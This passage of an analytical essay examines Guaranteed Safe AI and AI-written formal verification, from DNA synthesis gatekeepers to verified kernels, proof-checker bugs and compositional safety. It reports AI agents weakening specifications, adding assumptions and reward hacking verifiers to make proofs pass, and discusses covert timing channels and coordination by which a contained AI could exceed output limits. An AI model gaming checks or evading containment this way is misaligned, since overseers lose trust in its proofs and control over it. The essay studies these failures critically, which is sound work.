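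In January 2025 Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had certainly not proposed an automatic system for judging which DNA sequences are safe. Dickson had some reason to think they had, because they wrote in their 2023 paper that AI systems for biochemical design would refuse any design that was not "provably safe for humans".

Ammann tried to answer Dickson on the biology. She agreed that nobody could calculate how often an infected person would cough, but thought a bound would be enough. Her verifier would block a sequence unless it could prove that none of the resulting proteins would let a virus enter human cells. She accepted that this would also block some helpful gene therapies.

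Dalrymple has described a defense against viruses that avoids the biology. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that people can protect themselves physically, because a virus cannot infect anyone it does not reach. Masks and buildings that keep out contaminated air are expensive to make in large numbers, so he imagined a factory that would build more factories to make protective equipment.

| | Omohundro's whitelist | Ammann's cell-entry test | Dalrymple's mask factory |
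|---|---|---|---|
| What is proved | The machine makes only sequences that the board has signed | In the model, no protein from the sequence lets a virus into human cells | In the model, the factory makes only the specified equipment |
| What is assumed | The board judges correctly, and nobody can bypass the lock | The model allows for every way in, and the machine obeys the verdict | The model of the factory is sound, and the equipment works and reaches people in time |
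| What is wrongly blocked | Harmless sequences that nobody has reviewed | Some useful therapies | No DNA, but any other useful product of the factory |
| What gets through | Dangerous sequences that the board signed by mistake | Sequences that do harm in some other way | Every dangerous sequence that anyone makes |

The most practical proof about DNA is that the machine makes only sequences on the whitelist, because proving this requires no biology. For the same reason, the proof does not show that any sequence is harmless. If the board wrongly approves one sequence in 100,000, a list of a million will contain about ten dangerous ones, and the machine will make them while still meeting its specification.

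Hatfield-Dodds objected to this kind of shift in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that adding a world model and a specification had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", and that he would rather people studied the threats directly. In this case, moving the problem helps, because without the lock the board's verdict is only advice that a customer can ignore. But the board still has to study the threats, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

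Ammann's test is the only one of the three that would prove something about what a sequence does in the body, but it is also the hardest to build. Another participant in the debate with Dickson compared the problem to software. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as they intend, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, they would need a description of every server it might reach. Proving that DNA is harmless is like this second task, and biologists understand cells far less well than programmers understand servers.

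A cautious model avoids some of this work by blocking whatever it cannot clear, but the cost grows quickly. Suppose the model wrongly suspects 5 per cent of harmless proteins, and its errors are independent. It will then block about 40 per cent of the harmless sequences that code for ten proteins, since

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Ammann suggested allowing a suspect sequence once scientists have a countermeasure ready. This would keep many therapies from being blocked, but safety would then depend on detecting an outbreak and delivering the countermeasure in time, and the verifier cannot prove that either will happen. She acknowledged that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

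Dalrymple's factory has the easiest specification for people to audit, and its masks would also help against a virus from an old machine without a lock. But the proof shows only that the factory won't add a new danger, not whether anyone will fall ill. Protection against the virus depends on ordinary engineering and public health.

### Why conversation resists specification

All three proposals concern machines whose permitted products people can describe. A chatbot, however, produces text, and the harm a text does depends on who reads it. "The house is empty until Sunday" is useful both to a neighbour who feeds the cat and to a burglar, so no rule about the sentence alone can permit one use and prevent the other.

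Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must not give harmful advice. A verifier would need a very detailed world model to predict the effects of each piece of advice. They also consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must not give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can yet reliably read a large network's beliefs. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A user might post an answer online or use it in a political speech, so the modeller does not know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people who see it out of context.

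The coalition usually models people as able to do anything physically possible, which makes the problem worse here. In a traffic model, a car may still pass verification under this assumption if it drives slowly enough around pedestrians. But if a reader can do anything with an answer, some possible reader will do harm with almost any useful one, so the verifier would have to reject nearly everything.

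Ammann conceded in January 2025 that formally specifying safety seems intractable in a domain as open as natural language, and that GS AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. Dalrymple set a similar limit in 2026. He thinks safety cases are possible for narrow applications in which people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard.

This is a large concession, because general-purpose assistants are the most widely used form of advanced AI. Developers can still prove things about what an assistant does through other software. For example, they can verify a program it has written, or a lock that stops it from making payments above a set amount. But they cannot prove in this way that it will not manipulate the person it is talking to. Ammann had given manipulation as one reason people may need GS AI, and her answer is containment, where people do not talk to the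 most dangerous systems.

Of the four camps, only the Bayesian camp offers a safeguard for conversation itself, since its guardrail can estimate the chance of a harm described in ordinary language. But this approach works without a formal specification, so it cannot prove that a particular answer is safe.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect definition of harm does not determine how much harm people should accept. Under the coalition's definition of GS AI, a specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

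Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to the approval of new medicines. Society would agree on safety standards, and a developer would have to prove that its AI system met them. Unlike drug regulation, the plan would use hardware to enforce the standards automatically. This would remove the risk of a careless or corrupt inspector, but leave no official to make an exception when a standard turns out to be wrong.

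A specification should not simply copy the risks that people accept in daily life. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit halves a car's one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip. Most customers prefer the faster car even when they know the figures. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. A manufacturer that wrote the same assumption into its specification would ignore about 500 extra deaths in every billion trips.

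ARIA has made the choice of limits a research topic. It called for proposals on how diverse groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and Dalrymple's programme then funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy. The research questions include which tools help people reach a considered view through discussion, and the mathematical problem of how to strike a bargain between people whose tolerances for risk are irreconcilable.

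How views are combined can matter more than the views themselves. Suppose three groups would accept a yearly chance of disaster of one in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. The average is about one in 3,000, the median is one in 100,000, and giving every group a veto sets the limit at one in 10 million. The average is more than 3,000 times the limit set by veto.

The method also affects whether people have a reason to be honest. If the first group claims it would accept a risk of one in ten, the average rises to about one in 30, while the median does not change. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), including Russell, studied this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which extends Russell's game to many people. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, so people may strategically mislead the robot about what they want. One remedy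 they explored is to have people reveal their preferences through choices that leave them worse off if they pretend.

A limit on total risk also doesn't restrict who bears it. A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 causes the same total harm whether those people are spread randomly across the population or all live in one neighbourhood. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the average harm in an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose the margin and the penalty.

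Ammann's 2026 thesis still treats these matters as open challenges. It aims for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". For DNA synthesis, the affected public is especially hard to consult. A national board would approve sequences for its own country's laboratories, but a virus resulting from one of its mistakes could spread worldwide.

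## Verified software components as the near-term target

Engineers can state precisely what a file system or an encryption routine should do, but nobody can yet do that for a chatbot. Proponents of verified components therefore want to start by proving limited properties of programs that people already depend on, with AI systems writing most of the proofs.

Leo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, explained why verification is urgent in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Google and Microsoft reported that AI wrote 25 to 30 per cent of their new code, and AI agents at Anthropic had produced a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000, but nobody had proved it correct. The obstacle to verification has always been the labour involved. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a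 thesis that Tegmark supervised, wrote that verified projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones can take experts years. Developers have therefore verified little apart from kernels, compilers, and software for cryptography and access control.

### The record before AI

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks of verified software. One is CompCert, a C compiler that took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. The other is seL4, the first general-purpose kernel with a formal proof, which Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed in Australia in 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and every other program depends on it because it controls the memory and the processors.

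seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof ran to some 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two. Klein's team proved that everything the C code can do is something that an abstract specification of the kernel allows. It follows that the code never reads memory through an invalid pointer or writes past the end of a buffer. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The final stage of the proof uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also come to light through testing and early use.

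DARPA, the American defence research agency, then tested this kind of software against attackers. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA. A red team of professional attackers first took control of a small quadcopter that ran ordinary software. Engineers then rewrote the software in languages that rule out common errors and proved properties of the most important parts. Given six weeks and the full source code, the red team failed to take control again.

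The programme also used Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Not all of its software was verified. Engineers divided its mission computer into compartments that seL4 kept apart, and put unverified programs, such as the one for the camera, in a compartment of their own. The red team started with full control of that compartment. They could crash the software inside it but could not break out and disturb the flight.

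This is the best evidence for the camp's central claim that a small verified part in the right place can protect a much larger unverified system. But it was still a test, and six weeks of work by one human team cannot show everything an AI system might find.

### Adding two binary numbers, with proof

In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The term comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark. The paper contrasts vericoding with vibe coding, in which the AI system works from a description in ordinary language and produces no proof.

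One of their tasks asks for a program that adds two binary numbers of any length. A number is a list of bits with the smallest first, so 6 is the list 0, 1, 1. The specification first defines the value of a list:

- The empty list has the value 0.
- A list that starts with the bit *x* has the value *x* + 2 × value(the rest).

Whenever *a* and *b* contain only zeros and ones, the result of add(*a*, *b*) must also contain only zeros and ones, and

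value(add(*a*, *b*)) = value(*a*) + value(*b*).

A solution can work like addition on paper. The program takes the next bit of each number (or 0 if a number has run out) and adds the carry *c* to get a sum *s*. It writes down the remainder of *s* divided by 2 and carries half of *s*, rounded down. When both lists are empty, it writes down the last carry. For 6 and 3 it produces 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9.

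The proof needs a stronger claim than the specification, which does not mention a carry. The claim is that if the program starts with a carry *c* of 0 or 1, its output has the value value(*a*) + value(*b*) + *c*. If both lists are empty, the output is just *c*, so the claim holds. Otherwise, let *x* and *y* be the first bits, and *a*′ and *b*′ the rest of the lists, with any missing bit counted as 0. If the claim holds for the shorter lists, the output has the value

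(*s* mod 2) + 2 × (value(*a*′) + value(*b*′) + ⌊*s*/2⌋) = *s* + 2 × value(*a*′) + 2 × value(*b*′).

Since *s* is *x* + *y* + *c*, the right-hand side equals value(*a*) + value(*b*) + *c*. The sum *s* is at most 3, so the next carry is again 0 or 1. Setting *c* to 0 at the start gives the specification.

A program that omitted the last carry would add 1 and 1 and get 0. No proof checker would accept a proof that it is correct, because the claim about the carry fails for empty lists. The AI system has to come up with this claim by itself, and finding such claims is the hard part of larger proofs.

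An AI system can also take a shortcut by converting both lists into ordinary integers, letting the computer add them, and converting the sum back. Claude Opus 4.7 tried this on a similar task, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Such a program meets the specification but skips the bit-by-bit addition that the task was meant to produce.

### Benchmark scores, 2025 to late 2026

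Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in the languages Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which adds proofs to Rust programs. Some came from earlier benchmarks or the documentation of mathematical software, and AI systems translated many of them from one language to another. Nine language models received each task that passed the quality checks. A model normally had five attempts and saw the error messages after each one. Most tasks have solutions of under 100 lines.

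| Task | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Program and proof in Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Program and proof in Rust (Verus) | 44% | 30.9% |
| Program and proof in Lean | 27% | 17.9% |
| Proof hints for a finished Dafny program | 96% | 89% |

Tegmark usually quotes the first column. The rise from 68 to 96 per cent in a year comes from the last row, and it overstates the progress. The 68 per cent was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, but the 96 per cent combines the successes of several models. The best score by a single model rose from 68 to 89 per cent, which is still a fast improvement.

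By May 2026 the Lean scores were out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* reports tests on 423 of the benchmark's better Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of them in the original study, and the newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent under nearly the same conditions, without reasoning first. When GPT-5.4 could reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60 per cent within ten calls and 95 per cent within fifty. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the model time and tools.

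Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, later tested coding agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 existing Lean projects in the autumn of 2026. Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, solved between 93 and 100 tasks without special tools. With an added layer of tools and review, Codex solved all 100 for a total of $62. The software around the model again made a large difference. The same OpenAI model solved 93 tasks in Codex but only 67 in another agent, OpenCode. When Lwin also rejected proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions, the best score was 96. Some tasks fail this stricter rule because the project's own lemmas are unfinished.

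Whole codebases are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 43 codebases with 2,705 specifications and asked agents to write all the code and proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87 per cent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 codebases.

A codebase in the test has 63 specifications on average. If each one failed independently with a probability of 13 per cent, hardly any codebase would pass, since 0.87⁶³ is about 0.0002, so the failures must cluster in particular codebases. Ye and colleagues found that the missing proofs typically depended on a few shared facts about the whole program that the agent had not discovered, like the claim about the carry. The score of 27 is probably already too low for current systems, because by October Lwin was using a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which completed a 28,600-line proof about a formal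 language with some human guidance.

### A kernel in 102 days

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that language models tested in 2025 could prove only 38 per cent of a sample of theorems about FSCQ, an older verified file system. A year later, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) described using Claude Code to verify the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system, including its file system. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once and was not designed with verification in mind.

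The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. People would find such a proof unbearable to write or maintain, but only the proof checker has to process it. When the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, the agents repaired all the proofs within several hours. The project took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is under seven person-months, about a twentieth of the effort that went into seL4's proof.

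The theorem covers more of the machine than the original proof of seL4. It applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it uses a detailed model of a RISC-V processor. It implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, in whatever order the cores do their work. The proof also covers power failures. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

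It also uncovered a bug in the official RISC-V model, which serves here as the world model. If the bug had gone unnoticed, the theorem would have described a slightly different processor. The researchers' model of memory lets a core reorder its reads but not its writes, while the RISC-V standard permits chips that reorder both. The model is therefore not a sound overapproximation of every RISC-V chip, and the theorem holds only for chips that behave as the model describes.

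The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the kernel responds. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. They haven't yet proved that one process cannot read another's data, which the seL4 team proved for its own kernel in later work.

The low cost depended on the researchers' unusual expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both at MIT, wrote instructions to the agents that totaled about three times the length of their paper. They found the agents good at proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, the agents described every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long to handle. The researchers had to make the agents introduce the ideas of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days producing new lemmas without getting closer to its goal, and the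 researchers discarded its work and started again with a clearer statement of what they wanted.

Other projects show similar savings:

- Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts, with Claude's help. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that this took 27 working days and 39,000 lines, against an estimated five to six months without AI.
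- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, had AI agents choose what to verify, write the specifications and prove them, with almost no human involvement. They produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.
- Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, as its engineers write it. De Moura, in *Lean*, quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

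### Signal and the ARIA call

In November 2025 Tegmark said his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying Signal, which would become "the first ever formally verified messaging app". By April 2026 this work had turned into Signal Shot, a public project of Signal, the foundation and Lean FRO. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, called it a moonshot to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, described it as a challenge to the community and said his company, Cryspen, intended to contribute.

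*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) sets out stages of verification. In the first, one group proves that the protocols are secure against a modelled attacker, while another proves that individual functions compute the right results. One such function reduces a very large number, stored in five pieces, to a smaller one with the same remainder modulo a fixed prime. Its correctness is hard to see because it is optimised for speed. The second stage has to connect the two sets of proofs, because neither helps unless the code implements the protocol that was proved secure. The third stage covers whole conversations and the use of several protocols together.

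People write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. In April the project was still asking volunteers to write both, even for small functions such as addition. A month later, Tan reported that AI agents had weak early results on proofs from the cryptographic library that contains the reduction function. Tegmark's announcement was therefore premature. The planned stages also cover only the protocols and the library that implements them. Even if they all succeed, spyware that reads messages off a phone's screen will still work, because it doesn't need to break the encryption.

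ARIA has chosen the same kind of target. The programme that Dalrymple founded there turned to cybersecurity in 2026, after frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. In a call for proposals open until 1 July, the programme asked what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that people can verify today. Blue Teams on one track build components and prove their main security properties, while a Red Team on the other track attacks those components. This setup resembles HACMS, except that AI writes most of the proofs.

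A rolling call for more Blue Teams followed. Teams work in eight-week cycles and must state which attackers they consider and what they assume. A central partner then attacks each verified system. These rules should expose bad assumptions much sooner than a proof alone would. In early December 2026 the website of Dalrymple's old programme listed no winners of the first call, only a notice that an announcement would follow in the coming months, so there are no results to judge yet.

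### Bugs beside the verified code

A team of ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Requiring that decompression recover the original file is a weak specification on its own, because a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. It also covers only files that the compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send other files. The agents proved further theorems about the compression method, but none about the part that opens archives.

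The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library using Claude. The proofs and documentation were removed first so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual or damaged files. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the archive reader. A 156-byte file can specify that it contains several exabytes of data, and the reader crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The same kind of overflow caused Bentley's binary search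 to fail. The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

The camp can reply that both bugs lay outside the proofs and that none were found in the verified part. The blog post cites a similar result for CompCert, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. This is a good argument for verifying more, but it does little for a user whose program crashes, since an attacker will look for the weakest part, and AI now makes that search easy. HACMS handled this better by assuming that the unverified parts would fail and isolating them. This still leaves open whether such parts add up to a safe system.

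### Bugs in the proof checker

A flaw in the proof checker is more serious, because every proof depends on the checker. Lean's checker, the kernel, had several such flaws in 2026. According to the release notes in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make Lean accept any statement, including a contradiction.

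In the same month, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) explains that the proof was false and exploited a bug in the kernel, but both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Someone identified the exploit three days later. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short, invalid proof of that theorem, which Claude had needed 13 million lines to prove. Lean's developers have since fixed that bug too.

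The developers responded to Hulin's discovery by saying that the malicious program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has cruder ways to cheat. They recommend checking proofs from untrusted sources with a separate tool, which this bug did not affect. That is sound advice. A second checker written by other people will catch many errors, though the Collatz case shows that it will not catch all of them.

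These bugs matter more for GS AI than for mathematics. A false theorem usually does little immediate harm, while a gatekeeper that accepts a false proof may let a dangerous action take effect at once. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI system can get a falsehood past a sound checker, but Lean's kernel was not sound when Hulin tested it, and an AI system helped to find the flaw. A 300-line checker, such as Tegmark describes, would contain far less code in which an AI system could find one.

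### Empty theorems and weak specifications

A correct checker can also approve a proof of the wrong statement. Near the end of their project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the finished parts, and it replied that one part was unfinished. The theorem that files survive a crash assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the state that a crash leaves behind. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far. They then proved a proper version.

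Agents sometimes create such gaps while trying to finish a proof. Early in the same project, they would change a function's specification to make the proof easier. One agent ran into an unnoticed bug, then altered the kernel's code and added an assumption to get past it. The change can be small. In Lwin's example, an agent redefines "greatest element of a set" to mean "element of the set", so a theorem about the greatest element looks the same but is much easier to prove.

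AI systems can also learn to exploit badly written specifications. Tan trained a model to write verified Dafny programs and rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted one. Its success rate rose from 2 to 58 per cent, but part of the gain came from programs that met weak specifications without doing the intended job. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and changed the training method, the rate rose from about 10 to 31 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions to their benchmark and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak. If each of a system's ten components independently had that chance of a weak specification, the chance of at least one weak specification would be about 61 per cent.

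Proponents of verified software components have several ways to catch errors in specifications and proofs. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or contradicts another, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot catch a specification that is too easy to meet. Lwin has a second AI system review each proof without seeing how the first system reached it, and uses a program to compare the final statement with the original.

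The xv6 project shows a more powerful remedy for weak specifications. Most of its specifications describe single functions, and the proofs about other functions rely on them. If one is too weak, a later proof fails. The researchers therefore had to judge only the top-level theorem and the hardware model. The remedy works less well for a library such as lean-zip, which is useful to many unverified programs. No later proof depends on its specifications, so people have to judge every one.

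Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI systems translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved that the translations matched the originals. Software generated the definition of a correct translation for each statement, and the AI systems completed 97 per cent of the statements without help. Such a translation preserves any mistakes in the original.

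For new software, somebody has to decide what it should do. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, concentrates on this step. It has proposed a set of tools in which AI helps people write a specification and check that it matches their intentions, before other tools generate the code and the proof. Even experts find this step slow. Tan mentions an advanced mathematics project in which a team needed a month just to translate the statement of its main intermediate theorem into Lean.

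## Whether verified parts add up to a safe whole

The xv6 proof joins the proofs of many small functions into one theorem about the whole kernel. If the same method worked outside software, engineers could verify a hospital or a power grid one part at a time. Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, thinks this idea rests on a misunderstanding of what safety is. Proponents of GS AI disagree about how far the method extends.

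### How component proofs combine

In assume-guarantee reasoning, two component proofs combine when the first component's guarantee implies the second one's assumption.

Suppose a hospital pump must never deliver more than 11 millilitres of a drug per hour, and engineers have proved two statements:

- The dosing program never orders more than 10 ml an hour, whatever anyone types into it.
- If the pump receives an order for at most 12 ml an hour, it delivers at most 5 per cent more than the order.

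The program is guaranteed to order at most 10 ml, which satisfies the pump's assumption that orders are at most 12 ml. The pump therefore delivers at most 10.5 ml an hour. If the pump's proof covered only orders up to 8 ml, both proofs would still be correct, but together they would not establish a limit on delivery, because the program might order more than 8 ml.

Suppose the hospital buys a cheaper pump that takes replaceable syringes, unlike this one, whose syringe is built in. The cheaper pump pushes the plunger at a set speed, so the flow depends on the width of the syringe. Its proof assumes an inner diameter of 20 millimetres, but nothing in the dosing program's proof implies that the syringe will be that size. If a nurse fits a 30-millimetre syringe, the cross-section is 2.25 times as large and the pump can deliver almost 24 ml an hour, even though both proofs are correct.

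Engineers could add a sensor that stops the pump unless the syringe is the right size. The sensor's guarantee would supply the missing assumption, but its own proof would need another, perhaps that the sensor is clean. This chain eventually ends in assumptions that people accept on evidence instead of proof. A careful combination of the proofs lists all of these in the theorem about the whole system, where people can examine them. Problems arise when someone leaves one out and still calls the whole system verified.

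A dispute about cryptographic software shows why it matters which parts of a system are verified. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Cryspen replied that none of them was in the verified code, and Symbolic Software then published a post saying it had found bugs there too. Whoever is right about the later bugs, people who use a library run all of it, including the parts without proofs.

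Some properties can hold for each part of a system but not for the whole. Suppose one program publishes the total pay of a team of ten, and another publishes the total for everyone except the manager. Neither figure reveals anyone's salary on its own, but subtracting one from the other gives the manager's. Engineers would have to state and prove privacy for the two programs together.

### A thousand assumptions

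Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and each relies on one unproved assumption that has at most a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most

1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1 per cent.

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Lowering it to one in a million would require assumptions that each fail with a probability of at most one in a billion. Engineers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a single assumption meets that limit. If all the components rely on the same assumption, such as one about the processor, it counts only once and the bound falls to one in 100,000. But if that assumption fails, it can invalidate all 1,000 guarantees.

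The calculation treats failures as accidents, but an attacker who can choose among 1,000 assumptions needs to break only one. Omohundro raised the problem of attackers in August 2024, in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a document based on his conversations with Goldhaber. He wrote that ordinary probability is enough for events that an adversary cannot affect, but not for events that only look random. For example, engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but someone who tampers with the manufacture of the beams can make those models wrong. Omohundro therefore wants formal models to include the ways an attacker could break their assumptions.

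The 1 per cent figure also leaves out any route to harm that is not in the model. For example, a nurse can inject the drug by hand, and an AI system that cannot override the pump might persuade a nurse to do so. More proofs about the pump would not reduce that risk.

Hatfield-Dodds wrote that "safety is a system property" and depends on the surrounding social and technical context. He recommended *Engineering a Safer World*, in which the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents often come from interactions between components that all work as designed. Omohundro agrees that safety is "a systems issue" and that a weakness at one level can spread to others. He concludes that every level needs its own model and proof, and that makers of self-driving cars should have to supply certificates that a machine can check.

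Proponents disagree about whether anyone can write the models for the upper levels. Omohundro asked why a ship that had lost power could not use its backup supply to stop, and why the port had not provided tugboats. A proof about the generators could have helped with the first problem, but the second concerns the port. Hatfield-Dodds suggested modelling a biology laboratory as an exercise. The modeller has to block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies how to alter wild species. Nobody in the discussion attempted the exercise.

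### Building up from hardware, or down from the system

Tegmark and Omohundro would start their hierarchy with secure hardware and build programs, contracts and institutions on top of it. Omohundro argued in 2024 that without an unbreakable hardware layer, nobody could fully trust a social contract to be carried out. His document with Goldhaber proposes a library of reusable specifications that engineers can combine, and small demonstration networks, such as a secure camera system, with proofs from the hardware up.

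This order makes sense, because a flaw at the bottom undermines everything above it. But each higher level also needs new assumptions that the lower levels cannot supply. For example, a verified camera could prove that a picture came from its sensor unaltered, but not that the scene was genuine.

Seshia starts at the other end when a component, such as a camera's neural network, has no formal specification of its own. Engineers take the rule for the whole car, that it must never hit an obstacle, and work back to what the network has to get right. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres a second every second. It needs

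20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres

to stop. If the network misses a stationary obstacle at 80 metres but reports it at 60, the mistake is harmless. Missing it until the car is 40 metres away causes a crash.

Engineers now know which errors matter and can concentrate their tests on them. They still cannot prove that the network avoids those errors, so the theorem about the car depends on a premise supported only by tests. Chip designers, by contrast, can prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly, but they still rely on simulation for large designs made of many such circuits.

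Ammann expects breadth to come from many narrow applications. She argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that one workflow could produce them, and that developers could reuse a world model and specification with successive AI systems, which would spread the cost of building them. This is a good argument about productivity, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees combine into a broader one. A model of the power grid may assume that fuel arrives on time, while a model of the fuel supply assumes that the pumps have electricity. A storm can break both assumptions at once, and only a model that contains both systems would show what happens next.

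Dalrymple needs less from the whole, because he uses verification only to narrow what a contained AI system can do. But the limit of one bit per answer covers only the content of the reply. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the system could also send information through how long it takes to reply or how much energy it uses. If an observer can distinguish eight different delays, each reply carries up to

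log₂(2 × 8) = 4 bits,

so 1,000 replies could carry 4,000 bits instead of 1,000. Operators can close this channel by releasing every reply after the same delay, but first they have to think of it. The commenter also warned that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute might do more psychological harm than the same number over a year, and that several AI systems might coordinate. Ten systems with a limit of 100 bits each could then deliver a 1,000-bit message, although each had kept to its limit.

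### Closed domains and dangerous AI

In January 2025, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates of GS AI cite closed domains when they discuss feasibility and advanced AI when they discuss importance. He found a similar tension in their calling existing safety work inadequate while presenting GS AI as a complement to it. He acknowledged that the conflicting claims often come from different advocates, but said this did not make them less frustrating.

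The second half of the complaint is weak, because testing can be inadequate on its own and still be useful alongside proofs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that he quite likes formal verification and values combining it with other methods, but that many papers "substantially over-claim".

The first half is stronger, and it also applies to advocates who do not contradict one another. In the August 2024 discussion, a commenter with experience in cryptography noted that Omohundro's document begins with superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Yet when the commenter asked what people could formalise, Omohundro mentioned prediction markets and voting procedures. The commenter thought this more feasible, but could not see how it would deal with bioweapons designed by AI or serve as an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the low ambition was "just for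 this initial stage", and that the more advanced solutions depend on it. This explains the order of the work but gives no reason to think the later stages are feasible. The commenter doubted that they were, because cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler concepts.

Tegmark's November 2025 talk is open to the same objection. He presented success rates for short verified programs alongside his hopes for controllable superintelligence, and only his conjecture about extracting knowledge from neural networks connects the results to the hopes.

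Ammann's post contains a better answer than either, because it separates the danger of an AI system from the difficulty of the domain. A hostile superintelligent system could propose tomorrow's schedule for the power stations, and the verifier would still have to model only the grid. An advocate can therefore consistently claim that the guarantee is feasible, because the domain is closed, and worth having, because the AI is dangerous. This works only if nothing except the schedule gets out of the container, and it offers no guarantee for the many tasks that nobody can specify.

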